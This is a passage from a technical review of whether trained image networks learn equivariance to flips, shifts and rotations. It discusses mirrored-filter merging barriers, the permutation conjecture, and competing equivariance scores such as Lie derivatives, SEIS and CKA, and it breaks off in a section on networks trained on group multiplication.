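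The original support for the conjecture was partly indirect. Entezari and colleagues proved a version for networks with a single hidden layer and random, untrained weights. They could not search through all the orderings for trained networks, so they compared the barriers between separately trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network. In experiments with more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of barrier behaved alike, as expected if separately trained networks are essentially reorderings of one another.

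### From the conjecture to mirrored filters

Bökman and Kahl apply the conjecture to a convolutional network Φ and a copy Φ̂ in which every filter is mirrored. The copy responds to a photograph as Φ responds to the mirrored photograph.

They first argue that training is as likely to produce Φ̂ as Φ. The initial filters are random, and a mirrored set of initial filters is as probable as the original set. If the training data are symmetric under flips, which augmentation ensures, then the mirrored sequence of training images is also as probable as the original sequence. If we start from the mirrored filters and train on the mirrored images, the outputs and the loss at the first step are the same as in the original run, so the change to each filter is the mirror image of the original change. The same is true at every later step, so training ends at Φ̂.

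By the conjecture, two typical training results should match after reordering. If Φ and Φ̂ are both typical, there should be permutations that bring them close together, so that

τ(ψ) ≈ PⱼψPⱼ₋₁ᵀ

for the kernel ψ of each layer j. This is the kernel constraint, except that it holds only approximately. Bökman and Kahl conclude with a conjecture of their own, that most convolutional networks trained by SGD on flip-symmetric images are close to GCNNs. The same argument works for vertical flips and quarter turns.

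They point out a gap here. To form a group representation of the flip, each permutation must have order two, meaning that applying it twice restores the original order. The permutation conjecture does not guarantee this.

If the match is exact and no layer contains duplicate filters, the permutations have order two. Mirroring the filters twice leaves the weights unchanged, so applying the permutations twice must do the same. In the first layer, the doubled permutation can therefore only move a filter to the place of an identical one. If all the filters are different, it moves nothing, and the same reasoning then applies to each later layer in turn. Near-duplicates can lead a matching program to choose a permutation that doesn't have order two. Given three almost equal symmetric filters A, B and C, the program may send A to B, B to C and C to A. This fits about as well as leaving them in place,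 but it takes three applications to restore the order. Bökman and Kahl saw such failures even in GCNNs, where they knew the correct matches, mainly because many filters were close to zero and therefore interchangeable.

A less obvious gap is that the permutation conjecture concerns barriers, while the kernel constraint concerns the weights themselves. Two networks with equal weights have no barrier between them, but the absence of a barrier does not imply that the weights are even similar. The formal conjecture covers a network and its mirror image, because it applies to any two members of a set that contains nearly all training results. But the experiments supporting it mostly used networks trained independently, whereas Φ̂ is completely determined by Φ.

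### Measuring the distance to a GCNN

Because of these gaps, the conclusion needs its own test. Bökman and Kahl mirror all the filters of a trained network and run training images through both the original and the mirrored version. They then reorder the mirrored network's channels to make their activity agree as well as possible with the original's, a method called activation matching. Finally, they average the two sets of weights and measure the accuracy of the merged network. If ζ is test accuracy, θ₁ the original weights and θ₂ the mirrored and reordered weights, the GCNN barrier is

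[½(ζ(θ₁) + ζ(θ₂)) − ζ(½(θ₁ + θ₂))] / [½(ζ(θ₁) + ζ(θ₂))].

A value of 0.05 means that merging loses 5% of the accuracy. Without the denominator, the formula gives an absolute barrier, which is easier to read in percentage points. For an exact GCNN with correctly matched channels, θ₁ and θ₂ are the same, so the barrier is zero.

The merged network also needs a correction. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) matched the neurons of two separately trained networks and found that the activity of a matched pair typically had a correlation of only about 0.4. Averaging two signals of equal variance and correlation r multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/2, which here is 0.7. The loss compounds from layer to layer, and in a deep merged network the last layers respond almost identically to every input. The REPAIR method rescales each channel to restore its usual mean and spread. For two ResNet50s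 trained on ImageNet, it reduced the barrier from 76 percentage points to 20. Bökman and Kahl use the same correction, which makes the comparison between networks fairer but also lets a merged network work reasonably well when its matched channels agree only loosely.

### VGG11 on small images

The main experiment uses VGG11s trained on CIFAR-10, with 18 to 24 usable networks of each type. The invariance error in the table is the difference between a network's outputs for an image and its mirror image, relative to the size of the outputs.

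| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flip augmentation | 87.9% | 0.41 | 0.050 |
| Flip augmentation | 90.1% | 0.28 | 0.040 |
| Augmentation, with invariance loss after 20% of training | 90.2% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| Augmentation, with invariance loss throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.0019 |
| GCNN (symmetry built in) | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.0009 |

Any two VGG11s merge fairly well after matching and REPAIR, so these barriers need a baseline. Two separate networks trained with augmentation have a barrier of 0.051. The barrier between an augmented network and its own mirror image is 0.040, about a fifth lower. The standard deviation between runs is about 0.005, so the difference in the averages is probably real, but it is small. If augmentation alone made networks nearly into GCNNs, the barrier between a network and its mirror image should be close to zero.

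Networks trained without augmentation have a barrier of 0.050, about the same as the barrier between two independently trained networks. The comparison is imperfect because the independently trained pair was trained with augmentation. CIFAR-10 is also probably nearly symmetric under flips even without augmentation, because cars and horses face both ways. If so, Bökman and Kahl's argument would apply to the unaugmented networks almost as well as to the augmented ones.

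The invariance loss makes a much larger difference. When a network trained with it is merged with its mirror image, accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. The barrier is 0.0019, close to the 0.0009 that the same procedure gives for true GCNNs. Networks trained with an invariance loss are somewhat easier to merge in general, but two separate ones still have a barrier of 0.037, about twenty times as high. Building in the symmetry does not make separate networks easy to merge either, since two GCNNs have a barrier of 0.066.

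This is strong evidence that a VGG11 whose output is nearly invariant has nearly equivariant layers, even though the invariance loss compares only outputs. Among the ordinary networks in the table, the barrier also falls steadily as the invariance error falls. Part of this relation is unavoidable, because a network that gives different outputs for an image and its mirror image computes a different function from its mirrored copy, so no reordering of channels can make the two identical. But the experiment also found that a nearly invariant network matches its mirrored copy channel by channel, which near-invariance does not guarantee.

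Bökman and Kahl's matches suggest that ordinary networks use a mixture of symmetric channels and mirrored pairs, while their GCNNs used only pairs. They also tried GCNNs with both, but these were no better in preliminary attempts. Their most accurate networks, at 91.5%, had the symmetry built into only the first two convolutional layers and used the invariance loss after the first 20% of training.

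### ResNet50 on ImageNet

For larger networks, Bökman and Kahl mostly used ResNet50s that others had trained on ImageNet. Two came from the software library Torchvision, which has an older and a newer training recipe. Four others had learned their features without labels, by self-supervision. The absolute barriers for the self-supervised networks and the network with an invariance loss can be calculated from the accuracies Bökman and Kahl report.

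| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | GCNN barrier | Absolute barrier (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, newer recipe | 80.3% | 0.28 | 0.055 | 4.4 |
| Supervised, older recipe | 76.1% | 0.23 | 0.038 | 2.9 |
| Older recipe with invariance loss | 75.4% | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| Moco-v3 (self-supervised) | 74.6% | 0.16 | 0.081 | 6 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 70.4% | 0.29 | 0.118 | 8 |
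| Simsiam (self-supervised) | 68.3% | 0.17 | 0.121 | 8 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 75.3% | 0.17 | 0.166 | 12 |

The supervised networks lose 4.4 and 2.9 points, while Jordan and colleagues reported a loss of 20 points for two separate ResNet50s. This gap is far wider than the one for VGG11, so augmentation looks more effective on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. However, the 20 points come from a different study with different networks, and each figure in the table comes from a single network. These limitations are unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, but they make its exact size unreliable. As with VGG11, the invariance loss nearly removes the barrier.

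The self-supervised networks do not follow this pattern. They are trained to produce similar features for differently cropped, recoloured and mirrored versions of a photograph, and three of the four have a lower invariance error than either ordinary supervised network. Yet all four have higher barriers. Bökman and Kahl call this curious and do not explain it. A network may be able to become fairly invariant to flips without having mirrored filters throughout. Self-supervised networks may also be harder to merge with anything. Checking this would require a figure for merging two separate ones, a comparison that was essential to interpreting the VGG11 results but is missing here.

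Image size also affects whether some layers of ResNet50 can be exactly equivariant to flips. These layers halve the width of the image by keeping every second column, starting at the left edge. If the input is four columns wide, the layer keeps columns 1 and 3. Mirroring moves their contents to columns 4 and 2, which the layer discards. With five columns, it keeps 1, 3 and 5, and mirroring only reverses their order. The usual ImageNet width of 224 pixels can be halved five times without a remainder, so each of these layers receives an even width and none can be exactly equivariant. At 225 pixels, they all receive odd widths.

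This explains why mirroring all the filters, which should hardly affect accuracy, lowered that of the older supervised network from 76.1% to 74.6% at 224 pixels. When Bökman and Kahl trained a network with the same recipe at 225 pixels, mirroring its filters left its accuracy unchanged at 76.4%. With an invariance loss as well, the GCNN barrier fell from 0.005 to 0.00007, so this ordinary network was very close to an exact GCNN.

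Bökman and Kahl write that the larger image size lowers the barrier, which is true with the invariance loss and for Simsiam, where the barrier fell from 0.121 to 0.103. But for the plain supervised network it rose from 0.038 to 0.056, or about 4 percentage points. With only one network of each kind, the rise could be due to chance, but it suggests that the even image size is not what keeps networks trained with augmentation alone from being GCNNs.

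### How the permutation conjecture has fared

The conjecture has held up best for very wide networks. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two separate ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 with no barrier at 32 times the standard width, but at standard width they found no permutation that removed the barrier. On ImageNet, their matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They also constructed weights, unlike those SGD finds, for which no permutation removes the barrier, so the conjecture depends on training as well as architecture. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) later reported in *BUMP* that barriers remain large after matching for ResNet20s of standard and double width.

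None of this refutes the conjecture. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) stress in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that a failed search for a permutation does not show that none exists. They distinguish a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks may need its own permutation, from a strong form, in which each network has one permutation that works with all the others. They argue that the evidence supports only the weak form. When they aligned two networks with a third, the barrier between the two fell as width increased but stayed much higher than when they aligned the two directly. The argument about mirrored filters needs only the weak form, because it concerns a single pair.

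Width affects the barrier in a more complicated way than the original conjecture suggested. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network. They show that as the learning network widens, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

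Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found stronger evidence against the usual reading of a low barrier. Sufficiently wide networks merge well with no permutation, or even with a random one, provided that one rescales the merged network's outputs when measuring its loss. For VGG11s at 16 times the standard width, merging reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without a permutation and by 7.0 points with the permutation that best matched the weights. For ResNet20s at 32 times the standard width, the reductions were 2.7 and 5.1 points.

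Their explanation is that the two networks barely interfere with each other. Each layer of the merged network produces approximately a scaled-down sum of the two networks' features. This can happen if each network's weights respond very little to the other's features, and a wide layer has enough dimensions to allow that. The merged network then acts like an ensemble, combining the two networks' predictions, even if their channels don't match. The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

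A very wide network could therefore have a low GCNN barrier without having any mirrored filters. This does not undermine the VGG11 results, because those networks had the standard width and merged far more easily with their mirror images than with unrelated networks. But measurements of GCNN barriers in wide networks should also include a random permutation as a control. If it works as well as the fitted permutation, the low barrier is not evidence of symmetry.

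Two channels could respond to real photographs as exact mirror images even though their filters are not exact mirror images. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the inputs a layer receives often occupy only a small part of the space available to them. If two pixels always have the same value, for instance, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change a neuron's output on any real image. In such a case, averaging the two channels' weights would do no harm, since the difference between their weights has no effect on real data. A low GCNN barrier is thus better evidence about how the features respond to real images than about whether the filters satisfy the kernel constraint exactly. The pictures of first-layer filters give some evidence about the constraint, but only for the layers where people can compare filters by eye.

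Bökman and Kahl tested VGG11s and ResNet50s of ordinary width, where the permutation conjecture has the least support. Their argument is therefore a weak reason to expect mirrored filters in these networks, and the evidence for the claim has to come from the measured barriers. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the barrier is lower in VGG11s trained with an invariance loss. If a mirrored copy were just another typical training result, merging a network with it should produce about as high a barrier as merging it with an independently trained network. That is roughly what happens without an invariance loss, but with one, the barrier is twenty times lower.

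## Equivariance scores compared across layers, models and training data

Merging a network with its mirror image requires a search for matching channels and gives only one number for the whole network. To compare many networks, or the layers within one, researchers usually compute a score directly from the features of images and of their transformed copies. Choosing what to compare is hard because nobody knows the latent action A_g of an ordinary trained network in advance. A score that avoids fitting A_g has to assume something about it, and several apparent contradictions between studies come from different assumptions.

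### Responses to very small transformations

Gruver and colleagues use the Lie derivative, which applies to continuous transformations such as shifts and rotations. If g_t is a rotation by the angle t, the Lie derivative of a network f at the input x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ_out(g_t)⁻¹ f(ρ_in(g_t)x)] at t = 0.

To compute Lf(x), one rotates the input slightly, runs the network, rotates the output back, and measures how fast the result changes as the angle grows from zero. If the network is equivariant, the result does not change. The local equivariance error (LEE) is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over a set of images, divided by the number of outputs.

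Rotating the output back requires choosing ρ_out. For class scores, Gruver and colleagues use the identity, so the score measures invariance. For features arranged on a grid, they rotate each channel's grid as if it were an image.

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to divide a network's error among its layers. If a layer h is followed by a layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + df · (Lh)(x),

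where df is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f adds, and the second is the error of h after f has amplified or weakened it. Repeating this step gives a sum with one term per layer. The latent action assumed between h and f cancels out of the total, because one term applies it and the other undoes it. A wrong assumption about a hidden layer therefore leaves the error of the whole network unchanged but can attribute parts of it to the wrong layers.

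Gruver and colleagues applied this to several architectures and traced much of the equivariance error in convolutional networks to downsampling and to nonlinear functions such as ReLU. In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed most. For a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for shifts as for rotations and changes of scale, although the network's design favours only shifts. They concluded that the main cause is aliasing, which affects all these transformations.

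Aliasing breaks equivariance, as an image eight pixels wide can show. Eight pixels can represent at most four cycles of a wave. A wave with five cycles produces the same pixel values as one with three cycles and the opposite direction, so its apparent frequency is −3. If the image shifts by a fraction b of its width, the phase of the true wave changes in proportion to 5b, but shifting the recorded wave by the same distance changes its phase in proportion to −3b. The two results agree only if 8b is a whole number, meaning that the image has moved by a whole number of pixels. Tests that shift images by whole pixels therefore cannot detect aliasing. ReLU contributes to aliasing because it puts sharp corners, which contain high frequencies, into smooth waves.

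Gruver and colleagues then computed LEE for 410 pretrained image classifiers. More accurate models had lower errors for shifts, whatever their architecture. Trained transformers often had lower errors than convolutional networks, but the difference was not significant among models of equal accuracy. Changing a ResNet-50 to blur its features before downsampling reduced its error, but larger models, more data and newer training methods had a greater effect. Some of these methods, such as blending pairs of training images, have no obvious connection with shifts.

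The learned equivariance was weaker on unfamiliar data. Equivariance errors were higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers.

The survey compares models that differ in many ways at once, so it cannot establish that accuracy causes equivariance or the reverse. It also measures class scores, for which assuming invariance is reasonable. Its results are strong evidence about end-to-end equivariance but weak evidence about latent actions in hidden layers.

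### Comparing each channel with itself

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues present the most direct challenge to learned layerwise equivariance in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022). For every hidden channel, they rotated its response to an image and compared the result with its response to the rotated image. They measured agreement by cosine similarity and averaged it over channels, images and rotations.

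Kvinge and colleagues trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits, along with ten networks that had equivariance to 45-degree rotations built in. All twenty exceeded 98% accuracy. During training, the outputs of the ordinary networks became more invariant to rotation, but the equivariance score of their hidden layers did not improve after a small initial jump. They concluded that augmentation does not tend to produce invariance through equivariant layers, and that the final layers seem to produce it instead.

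This conclusion assumes that rotating the input rotates each channel's response without exchanging channels. In the two-neuron network for |x|, for example, comparing each neuron with itself would miss the equivariance, because negating x swaps the neurons. A layer with a horizontal and a vertical edge detector would also fail the channel-by-channel test for a quarter turn, even if the detectors exchanged roles perfectly.

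Kvinge and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network unequally. When they scored the networks with built-in symmetry, they accounted for the known reordering of channels. They had no such information about the ordinary networks, so they paired each channel with itself.

Kvinge and colleagues recognised this problem and, in an appendix, checked whether filters had rotated copies. In AlexNets trained on digits, they took individual filter slices (the weights for one input channel) and measured the distance from each to the closest slice in any other filter, allowing quarter turns. The distance was zero in a network with built-in symmetry, as expected. It was above zero in the ordinary networks and barely changed during training, except in a pretrained network, where it rose slightly. Kvinge and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. One weakness is that the test requires a match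 from another filter even when a slice already looks the same after a quarter turn. The distances also depend on the size of the weights, so they are hard to interpret as degrees of symmetry.

The experiments therefore rule out one simple latent action and provide weak evidence against permutations. Kvinge and colleagues could still be partly right about augmentation, since the VGG11s that Bökman and Kahl trained with augmentation alone were only slightly easier to merge with their own mirror images than with unrelated networks.

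### Allowing channels to exchange roles

A simple remedy is to let each channel find its own partner. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, score a channel c by

max over c′ of S(φ(gx)_c, [gφ(x)]_c′),

where g turns or shifts the response of each channel on its grid and S measures similarity. The score for a layer is the average over its channels. This allows a permutation action, but a high score does not establish one, because several channels can choose the same partner.

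S uses Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean from each response before comparing them. Cosine similarity does not, so two unrelated responses look alike if both are mostly positive. In a ResNet-44, the correlation with average activation size was 0.63 for cosine-based scores and 0.11 for Pearson-based scores. With cosine similarity, layers can therefore appear to differ in equivariance only because their activations differ in size.

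Bruintjes and colleagues studied rotation by training a seven-layer convolutional network on six of the ten handwritten digits, leaving out those that most resemble rotated digits. In the early and middle layers, channels matched a rotated partner much better than they matched themselves. Part of this difference is inevitable, because the best of 20 possible partners will usually match better than any particular one. Still, the result is consistent with the rotated families that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, and suggests that comparing each channel only with itself misses a substantial part of the structure.

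Bruintjes and colleagues compared networks trained on upright digits with networks trained on digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees. In one version of the task the network had to ignore the rotation, and in another it had to report it. Surprisingly, the equivariance scores differed visibly only near the output. The early layers evidently develop some rotation equivariance from upright digits, perhaps because strokes already run in many directions.

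### How the scores change with depth

*SEIS* measures separately whether a layer keeps information about the position of features and whether it keeps that information in the same form. It arranges the layer's activations in a matrix with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel, and puts the activations for the transformed images in a second matrix. After discarding directions that account for the last 1% of the variance, it uses canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of positions in one matrix that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other.

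The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score also requires the weights in each pair of sums to agree. For example, if rotating the input only rotates a feature map, a weighted sum of the values at the new positions can recover each old value, so the equivariance score is high but the invariance score is low. The method therefore allows any linear map on positions, as long as the same map works for every channel and each channel is matched only with itself.

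ResNet-18s trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 were tested with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% and scale changes of up to 10%. Equivariance fell with depth from about 0.95 in the early layers, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both settled within the first ten passes through the training data. The high equivariance score in the early layers comes partly from the architecture, since convolution already makes features follow small shifts.

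This decline does not occur in every network. In networks that label every pixel of an image, equivariance can recover towards the output, especially if direct connections bring in features from earlier layers. Locating objects requires position information, which a classifier can discard. In a vision transformer, equivariance rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 in the middle layers and then fell to 0.47, while invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06. Removing the transformer's position information at test time lowered its average equivariance from 0.56 to 0.47.

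Bruintjes and colleagues also found lower equivariance in the early and middle layers of a transformer and an MLP-Mixer (another network that divides images into patches) than in four convolutional networks. This appears to conflict with the survey by Gruver and colleagues, but Bruintjes and colleagues compared hidden features after shifts of 1 to 32 pixels, while Gruver and colleagues compared outputs after extremely small shifts. Hidden layers and outputs can have very different scores. The transformer tested by Bruintjes and colleagues had low rotation scores in its intermediate layers but the highest of all six models at the end.

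### Comparing patterns of similarity

All these scores require an assumption about how positions or channels change when the input is transformed. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, propose a score called CKALE that does not require specifying the latent action, which is how the transformation acts on a layer's features. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard way to compare the features of two networks, to compare the same layer's features before and after the inputs are transformed.

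Suppose a layer produces feature vectors y₁, …, yₙ for n images and y′₁, …, y′ₙ for the transformed images. In the simplest version, one makes a table K of all the inner products yᵢ · yⱼ and a table K′ of the inner products y′ᵢ · y′ⱼ. After centring both tables, which removes the effect of the average feature vector, the score is

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of inner products, each treated as a long list of numbers. If the latent action is orthogonal, it preserves every inner product, so the tables are identical and the score is 1. Permutations of channels and rotations that mix several channels are both orthogonal, so we can compute the score without knowing which occurred. For example, CKA is exactly 1 under negation in the original two-neuron network for |x|.

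### A wrong assumption reverses the ranking

Schlesinger and colleagues tested several scores on networks whose true degree of equivariance they knew. One of the scores comes from Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, who look for symmetries without naming them beforehand. For a network F with a single output, they search for a matrix H that satisfies

Σᵢⱼ (∂F/∂xᵢ) Hᵢⱼ xⱼ = 0

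at every data point x. This means that moving x a tiny distance in the direction Hx does not change the output. For example, if F(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, the equation must hold at every point of a circle. The point (1, 0) forces H₁₁ to be zero, (0, 1) does the same for H₂₂, and the remaining points require H₁₂ = −H₂₁. Matrices of this form generate rotations, so the method recovers the symmetry of the circle from the function alone.

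In real networks the equation holds only approximately, so Moskalev and colleagues find the H that comes closest to satisfying it and call the remaining error the symmetry variance. Their method assumes that the output is invariant.

The test data were point clouds (sets of points in space), and the symmetry was rotation about an axis. The LEE here is a variant that divides the Lie derivative by the size of the features. Lower numbers mean more equivariance in every column.

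| Network | LEE | LieGG symmetry variance | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariance built in | 0.9999 | 0.00000 | 0.000000 |
| Ordinary, with augmentation | 0.3702 | 0.05760 | 0.008651 |
| Ordinary, without augmentation | 0.6413 | 0.06845 | 0.042468 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.16950 | 0.460116 |

The exactly equivariant network ranks last on LEE, and the untrained one ranks first. The equivariant network scores almost 1, as one would expect if its features rotate like arrows in a plane. The tip of an arrow of length r turning at unit angular speed moves at speed r, so its speed divided by its length is 1. LEE counts all of this motion as error because it is designed for features that should stay still.

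The untrained network, by contrast, does well because its features are nearly constant, so they hardly change when the input rotates or changes in any other way. Kvinge and colleagues similarly found that the class probabilities predicted by untrained networks were more invariant than those predicted by trained ones. A low error can therefore reflect insensitivity to the input, which comparison with an untrained network helps to detect.

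LieGG gives the correct order in the table, but it fails when the network's output is not invariant, as the method assumes. Its symmetry variance was 0.437 for an equivariant network whose output rotates with the input, compared with 0.00003 for an invariant output. CKA detected the equivariance in both cases. SEIS also failed to detect exact equivariance when the latent action mixed channels, as expected, since it pairs each channel with itself.

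These failures undermine attempts to rank hidden layers using a latent action chosen in advance, and with them the negative result of Kvinge and colleagues. They do not invalidate the survey of 410 classifiers, because a classifier's class scores should be invariant.

### What a high or low CKA score can establish

Schlesinger and colleagues prove that a CKALE score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, assuming the latent action is orthogonal. They justify this assumption by noting that every representation of a compact group, such as the rotation group, is equivalent to an orthogonal one. But "equivalent" here means equal after a change of coordinates, and an ordinary network need not use coordinates in which the action is orthogonal.

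In the rescaled network for |x|, negating the input rescales the neurons as well as swapping them, so the matrix for negation is not orthogonal. For the inputs 2, 1, −1 and −2, the CKA score drops from 1 to about 0.87, although the layer is still exactly equivariant. A moderately low score may therefore come from uneven scaling of the neurons.

A perfect score of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for equivariance with an orthogonal latent action. It shows only that the tested feature vectors kept the same arrangement, apart from overall scaling and a shared displacement. The matrix that maps the original features to the transformed ones might not work for other images, and the matrices for different transformations might not combine correctly. An invariant layer also scores 1, so the score cannot distinguish invariance from other kinds of equivariance.

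Considerable errors can also occur with scores very close to 1. Schlesinger and colleagues used a network with a known latent action and discarded some positions in its feature maps without blurring the maps first. The resulting aliasing increased the true equivariance error by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at about 0.999. The aliasing changed each feature vector a little but left the similarities between images almost intact. CKA fell to about 0.07 when they randomly re-paired original and rotated images, so it could detect mismatched images.

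Schlesinger and colleagues also consider mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Arbitrarily relabelling a layer's outputs makes the CKA score collapse, while mutual information stays at its maximum. They list this sensitivity as a weakness of CKA, but it is an advantage when testing for linear latent actions, because an arbitrary relabelling is like the encryption scheme that counts as equivariant if any invertible map is allowed. Mutual information detects whether a layer has lost information, but it cannot show that the features transform in a simple way.

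### What augmentation changes

Most of these scores rise with augmentation, by amounts that depend on the layer and the transformation. In the ResNet-18 experiments of *SEIS*, training with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale raised equivariance in the deep layers from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41. A layer can therefore preserve more information about an object's position while also responding more consistently when the object moves.

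Bruintjes and colleagues compared types of augmentation using ResNet-44s trained on CIFAR-10, with three runs of each. Random crops and RandAugment, which applies a random mixture of image changes, raised the shift equivariance of the middle and late layers. Horizontal flips had no significant effect on shift equivariance, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, lowered it in the middle layers. In every case, comparing each channel with itself gave the same score as searching for a matching channel. The networks had learned to respond more consistently within each channel, without assigning different shifts to different channels.

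The evidence for learned latent actions is limited because the clearest equivariance gains in hidden layers involve shifts and other small movements, which a convolutional network can handle by moving responses within each channel. Quarter turns usually require channels to swap responses, and training on rotated digits did not increase that kind of equivariance before the late layers.

Schlesinger and colleagues used CKALE to test a wider range of problems: image recognition, colourisation, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, the last two on both grids and point clouds. They used several architectures without built-in rotation symmetry and trained ten copies of each combination of network and dataset. Augmentation increased the final layer's score on most tasks but not on colourisation, which they suggest depends more on texture than on position. These comparisons concern final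 layers, where the training objective acts most directly, so they are weaker evidence about intermediate layers.

Even strong augmentation leaves equivariance errors. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), an image model without built-in rotation symmetry still had an equivariance error of 0.179 after training with rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. Its accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 86.5% across the four quarter-turn orientations, and accuracy on upright images fell from 88.0% to 86.5%.

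Networks can learn equivariance without explicit augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) describes convolutional networks that reconstruct fine detail in turbulent flows. Their equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, both with and without augmentation. The effect was stronger for flow in the middle of a channel than near a wall. This makes sense if turbulent flow contains similar patterns in many orientations and a nearby wall restricts those orientations.

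Augmentation also changes how networks represent untransformed images. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, compared the features of 10,000 unmodified CIFAR-10 test images across networks trained with different augmentations. They first rotated, reflected and rescaled each network's features to align them as closely as possible with those of the other networks. After this alignment, stronger augmentation moved the features along an orderly path, and different types of augmentation moved them in different directions. These patterns disappeared without the alignment.

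He and colleagues added noise to patches of the training images and found that weak noise changed the features about as much as a different random starting point did. They did not measure equivariance, but their result suggests that a small difference in equivariance between two individual networks could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Network size and a possible mechanism

Bruintjes and colleagues trained a 40-layer convolutional network with one, two, four and eight times its basic number of channels. The wider versions had less shift equivariance in their hidden layers, but their outputs were equally invariant to shifts. The researchers suggest that small networks benefit more from an efficient, equivariant encoding. The result is more convincing because their score should, if anything, favour wide layers, where each channel has more possible matches.

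Moskalev and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters on rotated digits and found that larger networks were more invariant to rotation. At equal size, deeper networks tended to be more invariant than wider ones. These results are compatible with those of Bruintjes and colleagues, because that study measured hidden layers' equivariance to shifts rather than the output's invariance to rotation. A large network may have enough capacity to produce the right outputs without an efficient internal encoding.

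Another experiment by Moskalev and colleagues supports this distinction. They trained the first three layers of a seven-layer network separately before training the whole network. This made the intermediate layers more invariant than ordinary training did, but the last two layers were almost equally invariant either way. Evidently, the outputs alone did not determine how invariant the earlier layers were.

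In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on point clouds augmented with transformed copies of each object. With few copies per object, the transformers learned invariance to shifts, rotations and changes of scale much more easily than invariance to transformations that distort angles. Invariance to combinations of shifts and rotations was harder to learn than invariance to either alone.

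The proposed explanation for rotations involves attention, the step in which a transformer gives each point a weighted average of information from all the points. The weight connecting points i and j depends on the score xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to an ordinary inner product, which rotation preserves. B need not have exactly this form, because the weights depend only on differences between scores for the same point i. After training with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights for new objects stayed nearly unchanged under rotation.

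Stable attention weights can still produce features that are not invariant. If the weights are fixed and we ignore normalisation, each average is a linear function of the points' coordinates, so it can rotate with them. The same mechanism can therefore support either an invariant output or a linear latent action, depending on how later layers use the averages.

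## Small networks trained on group multiplication

Networks that learn to multiply elements of a finite group offer a cleaner test than image networks. Such a network receives two elements, a and b, and must output their product ab. In S₅, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects, ab means applying b and then a.

The task is exactly equivariant, because group multiplication satisfies

(ga)(bh) = g(ab)h.

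The network is trained to output the product ab of two group elements a and b. Replacing a with ga changes the correct answer to g(ab), and replacing b with bh changes it to (ab)h. The group S₅ has only 14,400 ordered pairs of elements, so researchers can test a trained network on all of them. They also know every irreducible representation that could appear in the network.

Each group element is an arbitrary symbol, encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, so any two elements are equally far apart in the input. If the task is addition, the network can learn that 6 comes after 5 only from the answers.

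Under this encoding, the first layer assigns each element its own vector, called an embedding. With 113 elements and 128 dimensions, even random embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, so there are matrices that permute them as the group does. Such a linear latent action is therefore evidence of learned structure only if the embeddings occupy far fewer dimensions than there are elements, or if later layers use the action.

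### Addition on a clock

If we number the hours of a clock from 0 to 11 and embed hour a as the point (cos 2πa/12, sin 2πa/12), the hours lie evenly spaced on a circle, and adding three hours is a quarter turn. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) performs this turn. It takes hour 1, at (0.87, 0.5), to hour 4, at (−0.5, 0.87), and it also takes 2 to 5 and 11 to 2. Applying it four times gives the identity, just as adding twelve hours changes nothing.

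Replacing a by ka in the formula gives an embedding with frequency k. At frequency 5, each hour lies 150 degrees beyond the previous one, so the hours appear in a different order around the circle. At frequency 3, the step is 90 degrees, and hours 0, 4 and 8 share a point. Frequencies 1 to 5 each give a different representation by rotation matrices. These representations are irreducible, meaning that they cannot be split into smaller ones without complex numbers.

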